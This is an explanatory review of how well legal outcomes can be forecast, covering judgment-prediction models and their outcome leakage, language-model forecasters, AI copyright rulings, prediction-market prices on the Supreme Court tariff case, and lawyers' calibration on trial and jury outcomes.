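In *JURI SAYS*, Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues turned this method into a public website that forecasts pending cases and shows each prediction next to the eventual ruling. The site's reported accuracy is roughly 70% to 75%, but it can only forecast cases for which the Court publishes a summary, about 15% to 20% of applications. In 2015 the Court rejected or struck out about 84,000 applications and issued 891 judgments. Because so few applications reach judgment, the share of judgments that find a violation would badly mislead someone deciding whether to apply. This is an extreme case of the selection effect.

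Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied how the wording of case summaries can reveal the outcome. They used 33,158 UK employment tribunal claims, with short summaries of the facts written by a language model that was told to leave out the result. Human reviewers still found hints of the outcome in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims. The team then had a language model pick out, from the 5,000 most common three-word phrases, 200 that gave away the result, such as "respondents failed to". A model given only those 200 phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had read the full summaries.

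Removing the 200 phrases before training barely lowered the score, and Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments still contain useful signal after cleaning. That may be right, but their cleaning was rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model and a law professor agreed about which ones revealed the outcome only 53% of the time, roughly what chance would give. Other telltale phrases probably stayed in, so some of the remaining signal may not be available before a ruling.

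Some studies include text that reveals the outcome. In *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah (2025) asked models to write the rulings in Saudi commercial judgments from the facts and the court's own reasons, which no litigant has in advance.

### Does it help to know the judge?

The justices' records help people forecast the US Supreme Court, and some evidence suggests that knowing who the judges are helps with other courts too. The Groningen group's program was right 65% of the time on balanced data when it was given only the surnames of the judges on each panel.

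*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) compared models trained on a single judge's rulings with a general model trained on rulings by many judges, using 18,937 child custody rulings that French appeal courts made between 2007 and 2017. French law lists factors a judge may consider in these cases but doesn't rank them, which leaves much to the individual judge. The models were scored on F1, which combines how often a model is right when it predicts an outcome with how many of the cases with that outcome it catches. The best single-judge models reached 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model, which was trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. Patterns learned from one judge's rulings did not transfer to other judges.

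The 92.85% score is the highest of many, so it is probably partly luck. Mothers won 67.3% of the rulings, and a model of a judge who nearly always ruled for the mother could score well by predicting that outcome every time. The inputs also came from finished rulings, so a single-judge model may have learned how that judge writes up a case the mother wins, as well as how the judge decides.

In US federal trial courts, the parties usually learn who their judge is soon after filing, so forecasters could use the judge's identity to predict the outcomes of AI cases. But no judge has decided enough AI cases to train a model on, so the model would have to rely on the judge's record in other kinds of case.

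### Language models as forecasters

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, collected 30 recent freedom of expression cases from the Strasbourg court and scored OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 22 of them. With minimal instructions, the model was right in 82% of the cases. With an expert's step-by-step account of how the Court reasons, or with a strategy the model had drawn from the Court's guide, it was right in 77%. The Court had found a violation in 77% of the 22 cases, so always predicting a violation would have been right in only one case fewer than the model at its best. With only 22 cases, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 77% runs from about 57% to 90%.

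This test was also easier than a real forecast. GPT-5.4 read the facts from the finished judgment and received a list of the precedents the Court had cited in its reasoning. About half of the cases may have come out before the model's training data ended in August 2025.

Three law students rated the model's reasoning 4.45 out of 5 when it had the expert's instructions and 3.95 when it had minimal ones. But across the cases, more highly rated reasoning did not go with more correct predictions. One possible reason is that judges don't always decide the way a strict reading of the law suggests. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had tested on 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges had given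 the precedent less weight and favoured the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o is an old model, but Posner and Saran got largely the same result from many others. A forecaster needs to predict what a particular judge will do, which may differ from what a model says the law requires.

With language models, the leak can also come from the training text, and asking a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably prevent this. In an example from *TEMPO* (2026), a model had to forecast a disability benefits case, *Luther v. Berryhill*, using only what people knew on 4 June 2018. Three of the six pieces of evidence it gave were later court events. All three described a case that Luther was losing, but she won, so a model's memory can contaminate a test even when it is wrong.

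Court cases may be less exposed to leaked knowledge than some other subjects. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) ranks Supreme Court outcomes as less sensitive to it than share prices or athletes' contracts. In *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a test on court decisions from several countries, models were no more accurate on decisions they could have seen in training than on later ones, although only two models had training cut-offs early enough for a clean comparison. The main problem in that test was that the text given to the models could contain the answer.

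The usual way to keep a model from relying on memory is to test it only on cases decided after its training data ends. This can lower scores a lot. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had four language models forecast which late-stage cancer trials would finish and which would stop early. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a model rates a trial that stopped early as riskier than one that finished, where 0.5 is guessing. On trials whose result became official after GPT-5.5's training data ended, AUC fell by 0.14 to 0.24 for all four models. Claude still reached 0.72 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.65, while the other two were not clearly better than guessing. Claude's training data ran later than GPT-5.5's, so Claude may have seen some of these results.

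Even this kind of test can leak information about outcomes. Of the 136 trials in the later group, 27 had finished collecting their main data before 2024, long before their status became official, so hints about how they had gone may already have been public. Court cases can have the same problem when a settlement awaiting approval or a judge's remarks at a hearing make the result fairly clear before the official date.

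A search tool can also reveal the outcome to the model. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), which forecasts the outcome of announced takeovers, guards against both problems. It tests only models whose training data ended before the test deals began, and lets them read time-stamped filings and company releases but not the open web. In law, Stiglitz's Supreme Court model comes closer to this standard than the European studies do, because Meta released the base model he used before the test term began.

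On general questions, AI forecasters have caught up with very good human ones. When the benchmark ForecastBench started in 2024, superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) beat every language model. The 2025 report on the AIA Forecaster found that the system matched superforecasters on that benchmark but did worse than market prices on a harder set of questions from heavily traded prediction markets.

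Matching superforecasters on ForecastBench is weak evidence that a model can predict court decisions. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, so at most half can be about legal decisions.

### Trial judges facing new law

The models above learned from hundreds or thousands of similar cases. When two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in June 2025 on whether AI training is fair use, the only earlier US ruling was the trial court's decision against Ross Intelligence that February. A base rate of zero developer wins in one case is almost useless. Laplace's rule, which is common for tiny samples, adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, giving the next developer a 33% chance. Developers then won twice in three days, which raised the estimate to 60%.

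The two judges applied the same legal test, which covers the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use because the model used them to produce something new. He compared any competition from AI-written books to the competition from teaching schoolchildren to write, and did not count it against Anthropic. But he ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of pirated books to keep as a permanent library.

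Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer but disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. Chhabria thought that market harm mattered most, and that a model able to produce endless competing books could shrink the market for authors' work without copying any of it. He found the comparison with schoolchildren unpersuasive. Meta won because the thirteen authors suing it had not produced real evidence of market harm, and Chhabria warned that training without permission would be illegal in many other situations. Meta had also used pirated books, but Chhabria judged the downloading together with the training it was for.

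The hearing in *Kadrey* would have been hard to interpret. Chhabria pressed Meta on how its use could be fair if it ruined the market for a writer's work, but he also doubted that the plaintiffs had shown any such effect. A forecaster who noticed only the hostility to Meta would have wrongly predicted that Meta would lose.

A question on whether each court would find the training to be fair use would have resolved yes both times, but it would not have covered the claim over pirated copies, which cost Anthropic the most. Anthropic still faced a trial on that claim after winning on training, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

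European courts also split on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. It found that the model had memorised song lyrics, and that this counted as copying them. The laws differed, and so did the evidence, since OpenAI's chatbot could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. But a forecaster who relied on the London ruling to predict the Munich one would have been wrong.

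In one of the largest US cases, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, and in spring 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed its main infringement claims to go ahead. In late April 2026, with the suit still undecided, Danny Gallagher reported on the news site of the exchange Kalshi that traders gave the newspaper a 70.5% chance of winning. The San Francisco rulings do not bind a court in New York, and neither does the Third Circuit's decision in the Ross case, which came five months after Gallagher's report.

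The price was well above what the early rulings alone would suggest, since developers had won two of the first three. The newspaper's case may be stronger because it argues that OpenAI's products compete with it as a source of reliable information. That is close to the kind of harm that Chhabria wanted evidence of and that Alsup gave little weight. If a forecaster gives the *Times* an 85% chance with a judge who reasons like Chhabria and a 40% chance with one who reasons like Alsup, a price of 70.5% implies about a two in three chance that the judge takes Chhabria's approach.

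The price also depends on how the contract treats a settlement, which is how *Bartz* ended. If a settlement counts as "no" and has a 40% chance, the contract should not trade above 60 cents, however strong the newspaper's case is.

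## What do prediction markets add to forecasts of court rulings?

Nobody can score a price like the 70.5% on the *New York Times* suit until the case ends. Of the contracts on legal outcomes that have already paid out, the best documented is about tariffs. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on most US trading partners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president regulate imports in a national emergency. Importers and a group of states sued, and the Supreme Court decided two of the cases together in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. From September 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet on whether the Court would side with the government. People had traded over $10 million by the time the Court ruled against Trump in February 2026.

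In *Tiresias and the Justices*, Cherry and Rogers (2006) proposed a prediction market in Supreme Court decisions, which they expected to be remarkably accurate and to guide lower courts. Nobody built it, and the FantasySCOTUS league involves no trading. *Prediction Markets and Law*, a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, replied that enthusiasm for these markets in law was misplaced. At the time, neither side could cite a heavily traded legal contract as evidence.

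### The price of a government win

In September and October 2025 the price of a government win mostly stayed between 40% and 50%. It didn't visibly move on the days the two sides filed their main briefs. On 3 November the bank MUFG (2025) reported a price of 36%.

The Court heard oral argument two days later. Polymarket's price fell to 20% during the argument, according to live commentary in MNI's *Conservative SCOTUS Justices Sceptical Of Trump's Tariff Defence*. The price then settled at about 25%.

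Reports differ on how far the price fell. Fox Business' *Prediction markets put Trump tariff win at 24%* reported a 20-point drop to 25% on Kalshi, which implies a starting price of 45%. The Daily Beast reported a fall from 50% to 25% on Polymarket. Kalshi's news site reported a drop of nearly 36 points to 21%, which implies a starting price of about 57%.

The price moved again in January 2026, on less information. Torres (2026), in *Supreme Court Tariff Odds At 28% Prior To Potential Ruling Tomorrow*, written for the brokerage Interactive Brokers, gave a chance of 21% on the 3rd, 45% on the 9th and 28% on the 13th. The Supreme Court's docket for one of the two cases, *No. 25-250*, has no entry between the argument and the ruling, so no Court filing caused these swings.

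The government lost, so the result counts as 0 and the Brier score at each stage is the price squared.

| Stage | Price of a government win | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 2025 | 40% to 50% | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| 3 November, two days before argument | 36% | 0.13 |
| 5 November, during argument | 20% | 0.04 |
| After argument | 25% | 0.06 |
| Early 2026, high on Kalshi and Polymarket | about 35% | 0.12 |
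| 9 January 2026, Interactive Brokers | 45% | 0.20 |
| Mid-February | 29% to 30% | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| 20 February, morning of the ruling | 24% | 0.06 |

Nearly all the improvement came in a few hours on 5 November. On the last morning the score was no better than it had been the day after the argument, despite much more trading. Kalshi's volume grew from a little more than $1 million just after the argument to more than $5 million by mid-February, according to Asianet Newsable. Over the same period the price rose slightly, away from the eventual result.

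Traders also bet on how many justices would vote for the tariffs. After the argument, a Kalshi contract implied an average of 2.8, and three did. Kalshi's report named Amy Coney Barrett, Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh as conservatives who had questioned the government's position, but Kavanaugh voted for the tariffs. Traders did worse on timing. The Court had announced that it would release opinions on 20 February without saying which ones, and that morning a Polymarket contract gave an 18% chance of a tariff ruling by the end of the day (Webull). The ruling came a few hours later, giving that forecast a Brier score of 0.67.

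### Did the market beat the commentators?

Before the argument, traders did better than two obvious base rates. The side that asks for a hearing has historically won about 66% of the time, and the government had asked for this one after losing in the appeals court. A forecast based on that rate would have scored 0.44. MUFG pointed to the Trump administration's record of winning 21 of its 23 emergency rulings from the Court in 2025, or 91%, which would have scored 0.83. That record was a poor guide to a full decision on tariffs because emergency rulings mostly decide whether a policy can stay in force while a lawsuit continues, and the government picks which ones to ask for.

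After the argument, the traders and most commentators agreed that the government would probably lose. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reported scepticism among the conservative justices, though other observers stressed that the government could still win. According to Morningstar, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still predicting a government win in December, but he had an obvious interest in saying so.

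Few of these people gave a probability, so their forecasts can't be scored. "Sceptical" might mean a 10% or a 40% chance of a government win. The market's main contribution was a probability that anyone could check afterwards and that traders updated within minutes of the justices' questions. Investors seem to have used it. Bloomberg's *US Supreme Court Strikes Down Trump Tariffs* (2026) cites the lean in prediction markets as one reason stocks and bonds reacted only mildly to the ruling.

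In early February, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, put the chance that the government would lose on the largest group of tariffs at around 80%, while Polymarket's price implied a chance in the mid-70s. Adler reports both figures in *One Question, Two Tariffs* and, although he works for Good Judgment, does not make much of the gap. That is reasonable, because the government's loss gives the two forecasts similar Brier scores, 0.04 and about 0.06. If they had seemed equally trustworthy beforehand, the ruling would raise the probability that the 80% forecast was the better one only to about 52%. Even if the two forecasts had given the government a 25% and a 40% chance of winning, the ruling would raise the probability that the 25% forecast was better only from 50% to 56%.

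One badly wrong forecast is also weak evidence about a market's accuracy. In August 2026 a candidate named Hong lost a Wisconsin primary after trading at about 95% to win. Kalshi's founders replied that a 5% chance is not zero (Fortune (2026)). They were right that one upset doesn't refute a 95% price, but one correct call on tariffs doesn't confirm a 75% price either.

A market price also comes without reasons. The fall began while the government's lawyer, D. John Sauer, was speaking, perhaps because he argued badly or because the questions revealed views that the justices already held. A lawyer preparing the next case would want to know which, but can't tell from the price.

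The market price is also not independent of the commentary, since traders watched the same hearing and read the same reports. The economist Paul Krugman used the price as a measure of conventional wisdom (Krugman, in *Trump Tariff Trouble*). Someone who treats a 25% price and a dozen gloomy news stories as separate evidence is probably counting much of the same evidence twice.

### How well calibrated are the prices?

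Studies of hundreds of millions of trades on Kalshi and Polymarket provide better evidence of how far to trust a price than any single case can. Le's study found that prices of political contracts are too close to 50%, and that the size of this error depends on how long remains before the contract ends. A forecaster can correct a price by raising the odds it implies to the power of a slope that Le estimates. A slope of 1 leaves the price unchanged, and a higher slope moves it further from 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi, the slope was 1.34 in the last hour, 1.83 between two days and a month before the end, and 1.73 earlier than that. Across all subjects, it averaged about 1 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month before the end.

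A slope of 1.73 would lower the 25% price after the tariff argument to about 13%, which would have improved the Brier score from 0.06 to 0.02. But this correction is unreliable for a court case. Le reports slopes from 0.54 to 1.64, depending on the time left, for contracts about the Trump administration, which are probably closer to the tariff contract than election contracts are. These slopes would turn 25% into somewhere between 14% and 36%, so the right correction might have raised the price.

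Political prices can be informative even when they are poorly calibrated. In Le's data, they differed from the actual frequencies by 11.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 or less for the other five subjects. But they had the best Brier score of the six, 0.119, because they separated likely from unlikely events well. Perfect recalibration would have lowered that score to about 0.095.

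The favourite–longshot bias, well known from horse racing, occurs when prices are too close to 50%, which makes unlikely outcomes too expensive and likely ones too cheap. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tests for this bias in 588 million Polymarket trades. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while those who paid 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents per dollar. At that rate of loss, an event priced at 5 cents happens about 4% of the time instead of 5%.

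The result depends on how the trades are grouped. Longshots lost 6.3 cents per dollar when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1 cents when the researchers combined related contracts, such as those on each candidate in one election, into single events and counted every event equally. Even the 19.3-cent loss has a margin of error that includes zero. In politics, the bias appeared whether the researchers weighted by contract or by money. But contracts on court rulings often stand alone or in small groups, so the event-level figure may be the closer comparison.

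### Does more trading or less time help?

More trading does not reliably make prices more accurate. According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, the political scientists Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied about 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US election. Prices were right in 67% of markets on Polymarket, the largest exchange, 78% on Kalshi and 93% on the smaller PredictIt.

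Part of that gap comes from what each exchange lists. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy once Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of market, although PredictIt was still more accurate. Niche contracts, such as those on a candidate's exact winning margin, were the least accurate. Among similar contracts, those with more trading were no more accurate.

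A Kalshi spokesman objected that calibration is the true measure of accuracy and that Kalshi's is almost perfect. But good calibration alone doesn't show skill, and Le's data contradict the claim for political prices. Clinton replied that accuracy mattered less to the paper than its finding that contracts on the same outcome had different prices on different exchanges, and that the daily price changes were largely unrelated. If traders had been responding to political news, the prices should have moved together.

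Markets with very little trading do seem to be less accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that markets beat every poll-based model on the 2024 presidential race, but that Kalshi's contracts on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, were less accurate. Le adds that large political trades on Kalshi were associated with prices even closer to 50%, an effect that did not replicate on Polymarket. These studies suggest that a market needs some minimum of trading and that extra money beyond it does not help much. Most contracts on AI lawsuits will attract far less money than the tariff case did.

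The time left before a contract closes matters more, at least for most subjects. Kalshi's own researchers found that the average Brier score fell from about 0.09 three months before closing to 0.02 just before (Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*). The study covered 2.24 million resolved markets, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds*.

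Prediction markets on elections or inflation figures become more accurate as polls and other data come in, but markets on court rulings probably don't improve in the same way. The justices vote in private soon after the argument and normally say nothing more until they publish, so a price two days before a ruling may be little better than one from two months before. On the morning of the tariff ruling, the contract scored 0.06, about three times the Kalshi average for that stage (lower scores are better).

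### No study isolates court rulings

None of these studies reports a separate result for court rulings. Le and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe both include rulings in broader categories, and Clinton and Huang studied only an election. Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy* tracks over 23,000 political markets in 15 categories, but its headline scores are for elections, averaging 0.08 one day before the vote.

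Central bank decisions are a closer comparison, because a small committee makes them in private on known dates. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared forecasts of whether four central banks would raise, hold or cut interest rates. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, superforecasters scored 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159, where lower is better, and the superforecasters did better on 76% of days. Good Judgment sells the superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result. Many of the daily forecasts were also about the same few meetings, so they provide much less evidence than 1,756 independent forecasts would. The comparison still shows that a market is not always the best available forecast of a committee's decision.

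### Turning a ruling into yes or no

An event contract either pays out or doesn't, but a court can uphold part of a policy, send a case back, dismiss it, or decide it on a point nobody was betting on. In the tariff case, the exchanges dealt with this by writing contracts that would pay if the Supreme Court overturned a specific earlier decision. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears trade cases, had ruled in *V.O.S. Selections v. Trump* in August 2025 that the tariffs exceeded the president's powers under IEEPA.

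Solflare's *Will the Supreme Court rule in favor of Trump's tariffs?* gives Kalshi's rules, and *Supreme Court rules in favor of Trump's tariffs?* (2025), a copy of Polymarket's page, gives Polymarket's. Both sets of rules count a dismissal or a settlement as "no". Polymarket's also cover a tied vote and a moot case, meaning one with no live dispute left to decide.

The forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked in *Before 1 August 2026, will the Supreme Court rule* (2025) whether the Court would find all of the "reciprocal" tariffs, those on most trading partners, unlawful. The question did not cover the separate tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over fentanyl trafficking.

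| What the Court might have done | Kalshi and Polymarket: "government wins" | Good Judgment Open: "reciprocal tariffs unlawful" |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld all the tariffs | Yes | No |
| Struck down all the tariffs | No | Yes |
| Struck them down but limited refunds | No | Yes |
| Sent the case back without deciding on IEEPA | No | No |
| Struck down only the reciprocal tariffs | Unclear | Yes |

Subtracting the price of a government win from 100% overstates the chance that the tariffs fall, because the remainder includes the outcome in the fourth row. If a government win trades at 25% and there is a 10% chance that the Court never reaches the main question, the chance that it strikes the tariffs down is 65%.

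The issue in the last row could have led to a dispute over money. Adler had split Good Judgment's forecast into two questions because the reciprocal and fentanyl tariffs rested on different orders and facts. Early on, its superforecasters gave the reciprocal tariffs a higher chance of being struck down. The Court ended up treating them alike, which Adler calls luck for Polymarket. Traders on Manifold's play-money market *How will the Supreme Court rule on Trump's tariffs in 2026?* also took a split seriously, at one point putting "mixed ruling" at 43%, ahead of "unlawful" (29%) and "lawful" (24%). For anyone who agreed, the fair price on Kalshi or Polymarket depended heavily on how the exchange would treat a mixed ruling.

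The name of the case could also have misled forecasters. The companies in *Learning Resources*, which gave the decision its name, had sued and won in an ordinary federal district court. *A Puzzle about Learning Resources v. Trump* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court thought such suits belonged in the specialist Court of International Trade, where *V.O.S. Selections* had begun. The Court therefore affirmed the decision in *V.O.S.*, vacated the one in *Learning Resources*, and ordered the lower court to dismiss that case.

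Both exchanges had named *V.O.S.* in their rules. If Kalshi had used the same wording for *Learning Resources*, one clause would have counted a vacated decision towards a government win, even though the government lost that day. Another clause, on procedural dismissals, would have supported a "no" resolution.

Even an unambiguous result can mislead someone who wants to know what happens next. Under Good Judgment Open's rules, it doesn't matter whether the tariffs survive under another law, and one analyst whom Morningstar quoted before the ruling thought the administration could recreate some of them within days. The contract covered a power under one statute, so an importer would have needed a separate forecast of the tariffs it would pay.

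In AI cases too, a single contract on who wins can miss much of what the court decides. A contract on whether Anthropic would "win" *Bartz* could have resolved either way depending on its wording, and one on the result of *Kadrey* would not have captured the judge's warning to other developers. Separate contracts on each claim and ground would be more informative, but they would split traders and their money among several thinner markets.

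## How predictable are jury verdicts?

A forecaster of the tariff case could study thousands of past votes by the nine justices, but jurors have no such record. The court draws them from local residents shortly before the trial, they usually decide one case, and they deliberate in private without giving reasons. A forecast made months ahead has to rely on the type of case, the evidence and the judgment of trial lawyers, because the jurors haven't been chosen yet.

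Trial lawyers know much of the evidence long before the public does, which should give them an advantage in predicting verdicts. Researchers have tested this by asking lawyers for probabilities and by comparing the settlement offers their clients refused with the results at trial.

### How well lawyers predict their own cases

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), asked 481 lawyers from 44 US states about a case that each expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer described the minimum result that would count as a win, such as an acquittal or a certain sum of money, and estimated the chance of doing at least that well. After the case ended, the researchers phoned the lawyer to ask for the outcome and compared it with the goal.

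On average, the lawyers put their chances at 64% and met their goals 57% of the time. The gap is only seven points because two larger errors partly cancelled out. Lawyers who gave low chances did better than they expected, and those who gave high chances did much worse.

| Stated chance of meeting the goal | Lawyers | Average stated chance | Share who met the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–45% | 65 | 27% | 48% |
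| 46–55% | 97 | about 50% | about 50% |
| 56–65% | 65 | about 60% | about 53% |
| 66–75% | 119 | about 71% | about 60% |
| 76–85% | 80 | about 80% | about 57% |
| 86–100% | 55 | about 92% | about 69% |

The rows marked "about" are estimates worked back from the paper's test statistics, assuming that the answers in each band averaged near its middle. On these estimates, a lawyer who said 80% was only slightly more likely to succeed than one who said 50%. The published figures imply a Brier score for the whole group of about 0.25 or slightly worse, which is no better than always saying 50%.

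More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated. Those with more than ten years of practice estimated, on average, a 63% chance of meeting their goals and met them 55% of the time. For those with ten years or less, the figures were 65% and 57%. Years of practice are a crude measure of experience, since a veteran may have picked an unfamiliar kind of case. An earlier Dutch study by Marijke Malsch found that criminal lawyers who handled many cases a year in one field were better calibrated.

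Lawyers may learn little from their results because they misremember their forecasts. When researchers phoned them without reminding them of their original goals, about 66% said they had met their goal, although only 57% had. Two thirds of the 208 who had missed it were pleased with the outcome. Lawyers who wrongly remember meeting their goal have no reason to estimate their chances lower next time. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also point out that lawyers have to appear confident to attract clients, and that lawyers, unlike weather forecasters, can affect the outcome and may overestimate how much.

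The researchers also tried to reduce the overconfidence. They asked 212 of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fall short before giving a probability, while the other 269 gave one without this step. Both groups gave an average probability of 64.3%, and both were equally overconfident at the top of the scale. Eighteen of the lawyers asked for reasons could not or would not offer one. Among those who did, the most common first reason was a weakness in the facts of the case. About a quarter listed the judge or jury first, and only 3% started with the skill of the lawyers on either side.

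Only 31% of the cases in the study went to trial, while 59% settled and the rest ended in a dismissal or a judge's ruling, so the study is only indirectly about juries. The lawyers also set their own goals, and a settlement can meet both sides' minimum goals, so 64% is not an estimate of the chance of winning at trial. The analysis excludes another 378 lawyers who gave a forecast, mostly because their trials were postponed until after the study ended.

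### How taking a side changes a forecast

Studies of real cases can't show whether representing a client makes lawyers overconfident, because lawyers may choose clients whose cases they already believe in. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, avoided this problem by assigning sides at random. Over six semesters, 391 law students at two leading US law schools worked in groups of three to argue a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. One student represented the government, one represented the defendants, and one played a justice. In most classes, they had 15 to 30 minutes to read about the case and ten minutes to argue it. They then predicted anonymously which side would win.

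Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it. The students playing justices were in between, at 40%. The real Court never heard the case, so nobody knows which group was closest. But the two sides had read the same materials and been assigned at random, so the 30-point gap between them must come from the role.

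The bias did not require much time with the case. In one semester, the students got their roles five days ahead, and the gap was almost the same. An earlier study by Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin found a similar bias in students who had typically spent more than 30 hours preparing for a mock court competition.

In the last two semesters, Spamann showed a random half of the students a reminder that they were now giving a neutral opinion, not acting as advocates. In the classes that got their roles on the day, the gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. The sample was small, and the margin of error on the 26-point gap is about 26 points, so the reminder may have had a moderate benefit.

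Linda Babcock and colleagues found in 1997 that the bias disappeared when participants in a simulated dispute wrote down the weak points of their own case before negotiating. The similar request to the 481 lawyers failed, perhaps because they had real clients and had already committed themselves to a goal.

One possible remedy is to average the forecasts of lawyers on opposite sides. In the classroom, the midpoint of the two sides' forecasts was 35%, close to the 40% given by the students playing justices. But Spamann notes that only one side may be biased, in which case the average would be biased too. Lawyers who comment on an AI lawsuit without representing either party are probably a better source, provided they have no other clients with the same interest.

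### What rejected settlement offers show

A plaintiff who turns down a $50,000 settlement offer presumably expects to do better at trial, after allowing for legal costs, so the refusal implies a rough forecast. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) uses this idea to study 2,054 civil cases in California that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks failed. The cases came from a publication that compiles results from lawyers' reports. The study is reprinted in *A Mediation Skills Workshop*, a Contra Costa County Bar Association handout for training lawyers.

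Kiser and colleagues counted an error whenever a side's result was no better than the last offer it had refused. Plaintiffs made this error in 61% of cases and defendants in 24%. The award fell between the defendant's last offer and the plaintiff's last demand in only about 15% of cases. Three earlier samples, from the 1980s and early 1990s, had similar rates.

| Who decided | Cases | Plaintiff did no better than the offer | Defendant did no better than the demand | Award in between |
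|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 1,838 | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Judge | 108 | 43% | 43% | 15% |
| Arbitrator | 97 | 29% | 45% | 26% |

The last column shows that awards by juries and judges fell between the two sides' positions about equally often, which does not support the common view that juries are less predictable. Arbitrators' awards did so more often. The comparison is rough because the kinds of cases and the distance between offer and demand differ between forums.

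A 61% error rate also does not mean that plaintiffs forecast badly. Kiser and colleagues recorded an offer of zero when the defendant had offered nothing, so a plaintiff who then lost at trial counted as having made an error. Refusing an offer can also be a good gamble even if it usually fails. Across all the cases, the average last offer was about $112,000, the average last demand was about $667,000 and the average award was about $536,000. Before legal costs, plaintiffs as a group did far better than if they had all accepted the last offer, even though most of them did no better. Defendants as a group also paid less than the plaintiffs had last demanded. These averages depend heavily on a small number of very large awards.

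The lawyers' characteristics mattered little. Kiser and colleagues tested 72 variables, and experience, law school and firm size all dropped out of the final model. The best predictor was whether one side had made a formal offer under a California rule that makes a party pay some of its opponent's costs if it refuses the offer and then does worse at trial. When only the defendant had made one, plaintiffs did no better than the offer in 83% of cases. When only the plaintiff had, the defendant's error rate rose from 22% to 46%. A side may make such an offer when it is confident, which would make the offer a useful signal, but outsiders rarely see it before the verdict.

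### Who wins, and how much

The type of case helps predict who will win. In the California data, plaintiffs won some money in 20% of medical malpractice cases, 30% of product liability cases, 51% of employment cases, 61% of personal injury cases and 63% of contract cases. Predicting the more common result for each type would have been right about 64% of the time, compared with about 53% for always predicting that the plaintiff would get nothing. Using each type's win rate as the forecast probability, instead of the overall win rate, would improve the Brier score from about 0.25 to about 0.22. These results come from testing the base rates on the same cases used to calculate them. Judges or arbitrators, rather than juries, decided about a tenth of those cases.

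Plaintiffs' lawyers may give these base rates too little weight. Kiser and colleagues cite an unpublished analysis in which lawyers on contingency fees, who get paid only if the client recovers money, were as confident as other lawyers but won 42% of their cases, against 56% overall. Errors by plaintiffs were also most common in medical malpractice, where such fees are usual.

The size of an award is harder to predict. Plaintiffs mostly misjudged who would win. When a plaintiff did no better at trial than the defendant's offer, the average offer was $48,700 and the average award was only $5,700, so most of these plaintiffs must have lost outright. Defendants largely misjudged the size of the award. When the award was at least as large as the plaintiff's demand, the demand averaged $771,000, the defendant's last offer averaged $222,000, and the award averaged $1.9 million. An error cost defendants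 $1.14 million on average and plaintiffs $43,100.

Better information before trial does not seem to have made litigants better at predicting verdicts. California widened the exchange of evidence between the parties in the second half of the twentieth century, partly to encourage settlement. But Kiser and colleagues sampled cases from earlier years and found that the share of awards that fell between the two sides' positions dropped from 27% in 1964 to 14% in 2004. After adjusting for inflation, the average cost of a defendant's error was more than 14 times as high in 1994–2004 as in 1964–1974. However, the cases that still reached trial in the later years may have been harder to predict.

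Defendants seem to find punitive damages, which juries award to punish a defendant rather than compensate a plaintiff, especially hard to judge. They made errors in 20% of cases where plaintiffs sought compensation only for past losses, and in 37% where plaintiffs also sought punitive damages. In cases that also included claims for future losses, the error rate was 26% without a punitive claim and 46% with one.

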